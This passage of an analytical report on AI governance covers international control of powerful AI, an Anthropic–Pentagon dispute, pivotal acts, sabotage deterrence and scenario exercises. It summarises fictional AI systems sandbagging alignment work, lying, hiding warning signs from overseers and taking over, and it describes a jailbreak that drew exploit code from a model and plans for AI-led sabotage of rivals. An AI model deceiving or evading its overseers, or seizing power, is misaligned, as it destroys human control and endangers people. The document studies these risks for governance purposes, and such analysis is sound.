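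Forethought also wants physical checks. If the technology allows it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree to unlock the model. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to a kill switch. But a model has to be unlocked to run, and a government with soldiers at the data centre might copy it or disable the switch. The switches would also cause interruptions. If each of nine governments had a 1 per cent yearly chance of using one by mistake or in bad faith, the yearly chance of a needless shutdown would be almost 9 per cent.

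To get decisively ahead, the project would also train models with perhaps three or ten times more computing power than companies otherwise would. Forethought accepts that this would bring powerful AI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development. That tradeoff seems unwise unless the members have already agreed on when they would stop.

### Objections to concentrated control

A ruler usually needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse illegal orders. AI that did their jobs would remove this obstacle, so a few people who controlled the system might be able to take over a country. A company's chief executive could also attempt this by giving a model secret instructions, but a president already commands the army.

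Shared control is the main reply to the concern that a government might abuse the system. Suppose each of nine governments has a 10 per cent chance of having leaders who would abuse it. If these chances are independent, the chance that six or more governments have such leaders is less than 0.01 per cent. That figure is far too optimistic if the country with most of the data centres can ignore the others. The example still shows why a developer should care about how many governments have to agree, and whether they can enforce a refusal.

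A state may also be less cautious than the company. It may want weapons, or fear a foreign enemy more than it fears misaligned AI. An international project could be slower and less competent, and Forethought lists AI takeover as a possible result. Adding technical staff and outside reviewers would help, but the people who understand the system best may not want to work for a government.

Forethought suggests that if the United States built such a system alone, some countries could be alarmed enough to threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or even war. Its plan offers countries that stop frontier training cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have to trust that promise after the project had become too powerful for them to resist, which would be hard for China to accept. Early profits and some physical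 control would reassure them more than a promise.

A transfer is also very hard to reverse, because a government can copy the weights and keep them. Forethought's draft treaty would expire in 2045 or five years after artificial general intelligence is developed, whichever came first, but by then the project's controllers might be strong enough to refuse to renegotiate. A developer could train the model to refuse illegal orders before the transfer, but whoever can retrain the model can remove those refusals. Such limits are safer if changing them requires several parties to agree.

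A transfer might also be unnecessary. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one possible outcome in which progress meets bottlenecks and competitors soon catch up. In that case, a government takeover of the leading company would have concentrated power to deal with a lead that was about to disappear anyway.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts their dispute with Anthropic. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most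 of its other restrictions but kept these two.

Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use lethal force on its own, and that lawmakers had written existing law without accounting for the surveillance AI makes possible. The government's supporters thought a supplier should not decide such matters. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief on the government's side, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The objection has force, because a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work.

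On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and exclude it from defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including non-military business.

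Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since it implied that Claude was essential to national security. But she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

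On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government under the other law, which Congress passed in 2018. The court said in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

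The majority did not accuse Anthropic of bad intentions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson thought Congress had meant the law to cover deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings could stand.

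The judge in California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract limits and could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court instead looked at the restrictions Anthropic trains into each new version. A developer can therefore lose control of a version it has delivered and still influence the next one, which gives the government a reason to want control of the training too.

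On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November.

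In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, without waiting for the courts (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had kept its two limits, but it could not make the suppliers replacing it adopt them. Hegseth had told the company that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns.

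### The June suspension

Three months after the Pentagon's designation, another part of the government cut off all access to two of Anthropic's models. The company had released both on 9 June, Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected cyber defenders. They shared the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first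 known case of the US using export controls to restrict a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

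Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. It tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could reproduce the exploit. It argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over such a narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. Anthropic still supported a government power to block unsafe models, but objected that this order had not followed a fair and transparent legal process.

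These tests suggest that the danger from this jailbreak was small, but Anthropic ran them itself, and the government may have had evidence it did not disclose. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials made a mistake or reacted to something more serious.

On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

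The directive shows that a government can stop a commercial model within hours, which would be valuable if the model were dangerous. It also interrupted work that made people safer. About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing in early June, according to Fortune (2026), and those that depended on Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks. A power to suspend only one use or one group of customers would have done less harm.

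### Whether the developer can choose the terms

Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer can refuse a government's terms more easily than it can impose its own. The government never carried out its threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, but it could punish the refusal and buy from a competitor. It would have had less freedom to do so if every leading company had insisted on the same two limits. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

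A contractual limit on government use is weak once the government has its own copy of the model and the company cannot see how officials use it. A limit trained into the model is stronger, but under the appeals court's ruling, training it in can itself justify excluding the supplier. A law that binds the government would avoid both problems, since the supplier would not be imposing its own preferences, but courts would need enough access to find out whether officials were obeying it.

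A developer has the best chance of getting limits on what a government can do with a transformative system before that system exists, while the developer's staff are hard to replace and the government has less reason to hurry. It could ask legislators to require approval from several institutions before anyone retrains the model or removes its safeguards. If the developer waited until the system was ready, officials would have a strong reason to take it first and discuss the limits afterwards.

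An American developer may not be free to hand its system to an international body. If the government can forbid a company's own foreign employees from using a model, it can also forbid the company from sending the weights abroad.

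## Pivotal acts and the case against them

Handing a powerful system to a public body reduces the danger from rivals only if that body is willing and able to stop them. A developer that expects governments and agreements to fail might consider using its system to stop its rivals itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls such a decisive step a pivotal act. The AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano have argued against planning around one.

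### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky's *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely.

Yudkowsky made the definition strict because almost any useful work helps AI safety a little, and he wanted to stop people from calling such work pivotal. Curing cancer would not qualify, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged.

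Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears. Red aces stand for good superintelligences and black aces for bad ones. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

The debate over pivotal acts is mostly about acts in which one developer forcibly stops all the others, but a pivotal act need not involve force. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each would get about 27 years of thinking time a day to work on alignment.

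### The argument for acting alone

Yudkowsky's argument has five steps:

1. Building an aligned system does not stop other developers from building misaligned ones.
2. A single powerful misaligned system is enough to cause an irreversible catastrophe.
3. Governments and other institutions will not stop every dangerous project in time.
4. An AI too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop those projects.
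5. The first developer with a powerful system it can safely instruct must therefore use it to end the danger.

The second step makes one developer's success seem almost irrelevant. If ten projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 per cent. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries, but he does not expect them to get it right in time on the "first critical try".

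In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch quotes Yudkowsky's case for the fourth step and agrees with it. Yudkowsky argues that nobody has found a task that a harmless AI could do and that would also prevent every other AI from destroying the world a year later. He doubts that using AI to improve public debate would stop the next careless developer. His example of an act that would is the destruction of all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He later explained that he chose this example to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

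The earlier break-even formula shows why the idea is attractive. An act that removed all the danger from others would have an r of 100 per cent, so it would be better than never deploying whenever the action risk was below the inaction risk. With an inaction risk of 20 per cent, the developer could accept an action risk of up to 20 per cent, compared with 7 per cent when r is 30 per cent. A developer convinced that the inaction risk was 90 per cent could accept an action risk of up to 90 per cent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely catastrophe is if nobody acts alone.

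### The harm done by planning one

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch accepts that unsafe projects could cause human extinction if the world lets them continue, but he denies that the first developer must therefore stop them by force. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has a system powerful enough to shut down other projects. It can demonstrate these capabilities to influential outsiders who doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help bring about regulation.

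Critch also argues that merely intending to shut down other projects does harm. Employees change jobs, so rivals will probably learn of the plan. The rivals will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and try harder to finish first. In Armstrong's model, for example, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and a rival whose enmity is 0.4 can choose a safety level of up to 0.5. If the plan raises the rival's enmity to 1, the maximum falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

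The plan would also require the company to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to cooperate badly with outsiders and eventually to distrust one another. The chief executive would have to worry that an employee willing to violate other companies' boundaries might steal the system and use it against the company. Once the system was ready, the team would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. If the evidence that the system was aligned was still incomplete, the developer would be rushing when it most needed to test.

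These harms occur even if the company never gets a chance to act. Suppose the total risk is 20 per cent without a plan, and the plan raises it to 24 per cent by frightening rivals. If the company gets far enough ahead to act, the risk falls to 10 per cent. The plan then reduces the total risk only if the company's chance of getting that far ahead is above about 29 per cent.

Critch doesn't measure these effects, and a company might keep its plan secret for longer than he expects. But his prediction about outsiders is plausible. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from defence work over two openly stated limits on the military's use of Claude, and it is unlikely to be more tolerant of a supplier that planned to disable other companies' computers.

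Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down hardware running an out-of-control AI, preferably ones that do little other damage, but he objects to AI developers planning and building them. If a developer's AI system designed the attack on that hardware, the system might also be deceiving the developer about what the attack would do.

### A process spread over many actors

Critch still wants the world to change course, but through what he calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which computer networks become much more secure and special devices shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. Critch expects the process to be safer because it would not change the whole world at once,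 and easier because nobody would be constantly alarmed by one group's plan to do so.

Christiano goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), doubting that any decisive step is necessary. He argues that aligned AI could advance alignment research, give people convincing evidence of the danger, and take up the resources that a misaligned system would need to grow. In Yudkowsky's card game, forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50 to 90 per cent, although none of them would be pivotal.

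Christiano agrees that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He does not assume that institutions are competent, and the response to COVID-19 reduced his confidence that people would respond well to this risk. But he thinks AI will improve gradually. By the time a system could decisively overpower humanity, earlier systems would have greatly advanced human research or already caused a catastrophe in a more ordinary way. A lone developer would therefore probably face a world that AI had already changed.

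Christiano also objects to the amount of power a pivotal act requires. A company strong enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would rightly see it as a threat to their survival. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly governments would respond. A developer would need to be extremely confident that politics will fail before preferring this route to ordinary political influence.

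Developments since 2022 mostly support Christiano's view that AI becomes useful for research before it can overpower everyone. Models already speed up AI research and have found ways to reduce known alignment failures. But gradual help may not be enough. Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than people repaired them, and researchers report that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### Replies from Yudkowsky's side

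In response to Critch's "immune system" proposal, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He argued that a vague proposal sounds less frightening because it omits the force needed to carry it out.

The reply identifies a gap in Critch's example, though he had said it needed many more details. Several states can coerce people as severely as one company can. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as a rogue AI, and accept that false alarms would shut down harmless computers. But Plan A and the draft treaty to halt AI development have since described inspections, limits and responses to violations in some detail. Governments also have legal authority that a company lacks.

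In the same discussion, another defender of pivotal acts argued that an actor can become less likely to cause a bad outcome without making that outcome less likely to happen. For example, when the US drug regulator restricted COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it reduced the harm from faulty tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, a developer that renounces pivotal acts reduces its action risk but may leave the inaction risk unchanged.

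This defender also worried that involving more parties would slow the most careful developer and produce plans so complicated that nobody could see their flaws. If people treat the subject as taboo, a developer might have to improvise under pressure, without years of open debate to draw on. The defender would accept a process if it proved better, but did not want people to rule out a single act beforehand.

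Another participant replied that looking for pivotal acts leads people to overlook small changes that add up. If a safety campaign persuaded a fifth of the remaining careless developers each year, only about a third of them would be left after five years. That would be excellent progress if each careless developer added a little risk, but Yudkowsky argues that just one of those left could cause a catastrophe.

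### What each approach requires

| | Pivotal act by one developer | Process spread over many actors |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Enough to overcome every rival and any government that resists | Enough to improve research, defence or monitoring; some current models qualify |
| Trust | Very strong evidence before the first use | Less at first, if people can check the results |
| Time | The act must succeed before a rival catches up | Probably years, with continuing danger from others |
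| Other people's competence | Matters little during the act | Governments, companies and technical staff must all do their part |
| If the developer is wrong about alignment | A misaligned system gets the power to overcome everyone, probably permanently | Early mistakes may be small enough to correct |

A pivotal act relies completely on the developer's judgement of its own system rather than on other people. The developer in the deployment problem has only fair grounds to trust that system, and it can't safely rehearse an act that would give the system power over everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a much stricter standard from before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and no AI developer can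 show that its system is anywhere near that safe.

A company months ahead of its rivals also has little time to complete a pivotal act, and its system is unlikely to be strong enough to overcome everyone else. With a much longer lead, it could spend more time testing or persuading governments, and would have less reason to act alone.

Replacing a single pivotal act with a process of many small deployments does not remove the problem of alignment. If companies and governments use copies of the same misaligned model, many of these deployments could fail together. But people can stop after an early failure and learn from it, which they probably could not do after a failed pivotal act.

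The two approaches can also be combined. A reader of Critch's April essay suggested that a plan with less political support needs more technical power, and vice versa. The reader also thought a dangerous AI should be only as powerful as its job requires. If so, each agency or company that joins the effort lets the developer use a weaker system that is easier to test.

### Stopping rivals after a handoff

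In Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C, the company's models decide how to deal with competitors after the handoff. They have four options. The first is to share an alignment method, which works only if the method has a low safety tax, because competitors that are racing hard will refuse to accept a high one. The second is to stay ahead of everyone, but if the models' own safety tax is high, less careful competitors may overtake them. The third is regulation, which could require everyone to use a method with a high safety tax or could bar all competitors from building advanced AI. The fourth is sabotage, which Greenblatt and Larsen describe as ranging from hacking rival projects to taking over the world.

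Only the last of these, sabotage, is the kind of forcible act Critch opposes. Keeping it on the list gives the company a fallback if persuasion fails, but rivals that know about it have as much reason to fear the company as if it had planned sabotage from the start. The models would also decide whether to use it, when people could no longer follow or check their work. A company that wants to rule out sabotage would therefore need to do so before the handoff and train its models to respect that limit.

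### Whether states would sabotage the attempt

Hendrycks and colleagues think other states would not let one project become dominant. If the project lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, its government could dominate other countries. Either way, rival states would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

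States would start with espionage and covert sabotage, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that defending against all of this is impractical. Building a huge data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. It could still be compromised by insiders and hackers. They therefore think MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

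They do not expect it to remain stable without effort, so they recommend that states make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that each side must be able to see and sabotage the other's projects, and that states can improve both abilities.

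*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* describes Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres if the deal collapses as a version of MAIM, but the two countries would agree to it beforehand. This makes an attack less likely to surprise anyone, though a country might still resist losing its data centres.

MAIM makes a pivotal act much more dangerous to attempt, but it does not rule one out. To stop one, a foreign government must notice the project in time, decide to act and succeed. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance, sabotage would stop fewer than three quarters of attempts. Noticing may be the hardest part. Even with Anthropic's help, METR could give only an uncertain estimate of how fast the company's models were improving, and a spy would have to judge a secret project without the developer's help.

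The threat also affects developers that have no such plan. A foreign government may be unable to tell whether a company far ahead of its rivals wants to repair software or disable other countries' computers. A cautious leader therefore has a reason to accept inspection and to show what it is using its system for.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) weakens the case for acting alone most if states can reliably sabotage a leading developer. They could then probably stop careless developers too, so nobody would need a pivotal act. If sabotage were unreliable, a pivotal act might remain possible, but so would the disaster it was meant to prevent.

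### Criticisms of relying on sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that MAIM would work for long. Sabotage can disable a data centre, but it does not stop progress in algorithms and chips. Developers may eventually be able to train dangerous systems without large data centres, which would leave saboteurs with fewer obvious targets.

Covert sabotage may also become harder. A leading project could use its own AI to find and repair security flaws, and well-resourced states have rarely managed to do severe, targeted damage with cyberattacks, even during wars. If cyberattacks stopped working, states would have to rely on threatening missile strikes. A government that mistook an ordinary data centre for a secret project could then start a nuclear war.

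GPT-6.2 Astra's success in the UK AI Security Institute's December test partly supports Hendrycks and colleagues' view that states could still rely on cyberattacks against a leading AI project. But such a project would have its own staff and models defending it, which the test network did not, so the test does not settle the question.

Deterrence also depends on what each side believes. A government will hold back only if it expects others to sabotage its project, and it will expect that only if it thinks they see advanced AI as a serious threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that there is always a chance someone won't realize this. Nuclear deterrence has the same weakness, but AI capabilities change faster, so governments would have to keep revising what they consider dangerous.

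Sabotage might even make misaligned AI more likely. States would want systems that could defeat powerful opponents, which may encourage them to train AI to seek power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how large this effect would be, because states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway.

They still think deterrence deserves study, because it could buy time for alignment research and because a race to build AI also increases the risk of nuclear war. They do not know whether deterrence or a race is riskier, and prefer international cooperation to both.

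They also question whether the first country to build very powerful AI could dominate the others. In one of their examples, racing while its rival holds back is worth 4 to a country, and mutual restraint is worth 3. Once they allow for this doubt, the value of racing falls to 3, so the country no longer gains by it. The same doubt applies to a pivotal act, since a developer might provoke every major government and then find that its system is too weak to stop them.

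## What scenario exercises show

Researchers have written detailed stories about how the deployment problem might unfold and run tabletop games about it, because no company can rehearse it with a real transformative system. In the games, people play the company, its rivals and the government, and a facilitator decides what their moves lead to.

Writing a scenario can reveal that a plan contradicts itself, for example if a company with a two-month lead pauses for a year and is still ahead. It can also show which decisions change the outcome and what people tend to forget, but not how likely the outcome is. Eli Lifland, who helped write the best-known scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague scenario is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the steps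 before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent.

### AI 2027 up to the decision

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and each model helps to build the next. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the second of these models. By August, the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind, even though OpenBrain has twice as much computing power as all of China.

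OpenBrain is not a cautious developer in Karnofsky's sense. It has a safety team, but its leaders expect anyone who doubts the models to prove that they are dangerous. After more training, the next model, Agent-3, is caught lying less often, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

In the scenario AI 2027, a fictional AI developer called OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September 2027. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and they make a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. Training has mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, so it cares about that and treats honesty as an annoying constraint. It plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

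When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do those tasks badly. Probes of the model's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. But the probes sometimes raise false alarms, and each anomaly could have an innocent explanation.

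The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The company's leaders hesitate because a pause could give China the lead. In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. As a compromise, the chief executive proposes more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

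### One committee, two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5, which ensures that evidence that would make the committee stop never appears. China, now three months behind, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American president sees no reason to stop while winning. The two countries' AIs later agree on a joint successor under cover of a peace treaty. In 2030 this successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

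In the AI Futures Project's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The evidence is the same, but two members vote differently. OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, about five times the expertise it had before. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, catch them telling contradictory lies, and persuade the company to shut Agent-4 down.

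In the slowdown ending of "AI 2027", the leading developer, OpenBrain, replaces its misaligned model Agent-4 with Safer-1. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it has to reason in readable English, so people can see what it is thinking. The change greatly slows OpenBrain's research, because Safer-1 speeds it up by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December, OpenBrain has lost its lead.

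Government help keeps OpenBrain in the race. In November, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent by a quarter, and later by 40 per cent. In January 2028, OpenBrain has an aligned model, Safer-2. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls the most powerful AI in the world.

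### What the slowdown needed

Some of these conditions are within a company's power. It could vet outside researchers and give them access before an emergency, so that they already know its systems when one occurs. It could also refuse to train models that reason in ways people cannot read. This would be harder for a company acting alone, because it would bear the safety tax while its rivals did not. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models are becoming harder to monitor, so developers may lose this option before they need it.

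A company cannot take its competitors' chips. In the slowdown ending, the leaders of those competitors accept token payments and do not sue, in return for a place in the merged project. Without the competitors' computing power, OpenBrain would have used up its lead and then had to race DeepCent with no head start. The Plan C roadmap is written for a company without such help, which has to keep part of its lead in reserve.

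The least plausible condition may be the speed of the alignment work, since OpenBrain goes from the vote to an aligned model in about three months. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, ridiculed the idea that anyone could solve alignment in that time, and thought it would probably take more than a year. His view is compatible with the scenario because the AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as its best guess, and then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The project says explicitly that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation.

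OpenBrain's caution doesn't last, either. By April 2028, Safer-4 is far more intelligent than any person, and AIs have written most of its safety case. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind again. OpenBrain faces the deployment problem twice in six months and makes opposite choices. It survives the second choice only because the models happen to be aligned.

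OpenBrain also has an unusually clear lead over other American companies. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead places two American rivals just one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026. This smaller lead is closer to the situation in December.

### Where the dates stand now

When the scenario appeared, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, but their median estimates were later. Those estimates have since moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

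The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. At 75 per cent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent in early 2028. A separate method starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today, u. If u − 1 doubles every d months and an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of U, the remaining time is

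d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target speed-up of 20. On these estimates, reaching the target would take about 21 months from August 2026, until spring 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in a study it thought was biased downward, reaching the target would take 33 months.

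Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, over a year later than in the story. On that timeline, the committee would vote in early 2029.

The scenario's political predictions were less accurate than its technological ones. It predicted that the Chinese government would be merging its AI companies' research by mid-2026, and the AI Futures Project thinks outsiders would have noticed if this had happened. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the AI Futures Project now doubts that it chose a good survey question. These errors matter for the deployment problem because both of the scenario's endings depend on how governments behave.

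### What happened when people played

The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write its scenario. The project found that the exercises forced it to be much more concrete than discussions of AI usually are. A player representing a rival, for example, has to choose a response that a writer could leave vague. The published scenario doesn't include figures on how often players running the leading company slowed down, so readers can't compare the committee's vote with what real groups chose.

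Intelligence Rising is an older game in which teams represent governments and technology companies. A 2024 study by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Races destabilised the simulated world, cybersecurity became critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. These patterns support the earlier argument that an agreement needs verification and terms for a breach. They are weaker evidence about how often real leaders would cooperate, because the study relies on what facilitators noticed, and facilitators also influence the games.

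RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, which it described in 2025, begins later, during a cyber crisis in which AI agents may be attacking on their own. Players act as senior American officials. The exercise tests how prepared a government is for a loss of control, and is less informative about whether a company should have deployed the system.

Even a complete record of votes would give only a rough estimate of how often the leading company slows down. If it slowed down in five of 25 sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 41 per cent. That interval assumes that the sessions were independent and that the players resembled the people who would really decide, and neither is likely. People who volunteer for a game about AI risk already know what it is about, and they lose no money or reputation by pausing. The rules also reflect the designers' views on how difficult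 alignment is.

Comparing versions of the same game would be more useful. A facilitator could give half the groups a two-month lead and the other half a year, keep everything else the same, and record each decision. The results would still not predict what a chief executive would do, but the difference between the groups would show how much a longer lead affects people's willingness to wait. The same method could test whether players respond more to a leaked memo or to a demonstration of misbehaviour.

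### Success through modest effort and luck

Karnofsky's 2023 essay *Success without dignity* is a more hopeful story about companies no more heroic than OpenBrain. Its title answers Yudkowsky's suggestion that humanity could at best hope to die with dignity. In the story, developers build AI of roughly human ability and take fairly ordinary precautions. They try to reward honest behaviour accurately, train their models on situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and have AIs check one another. These measures prove good enough for AI at that level.

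The developers can then run a huge number of copies, some of which work on aligning stronger models while others improve security or look for dangerous systems elsewhere. This doesn't require a theoretical breakthrough or a global treaty. It does require luck, mainly in how difficult alignment turns out to be, which was also the main factor in Lifland's estimates for Magma. Karnofsky still saw reason to take care, because if the outcome is finely balanced, a moderate improvement in a company's precautions might decide it.

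OpenBrain also takes ordinary precautions and puts thousands of AIs to work on alignment. Its plan fails because Agent-3 does research that looks good to people but is not always good. The two stories differ on whether models near human ability can be trusted with alignment work that people cannot easily check. The 2026 experiments with automated researchers support Karnofsky on tasks a computer can score, but they fit *AI 2027* better on judging which research is worth doing, where models barely beat chance.

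### A national lead that buys time

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) presents two scenarios in which the most important competitor is the Chinese state. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips, stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' outputs, and adopting AI faster. In the scenario where the United States does too little, China reaches or nearly reaches the frontier, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

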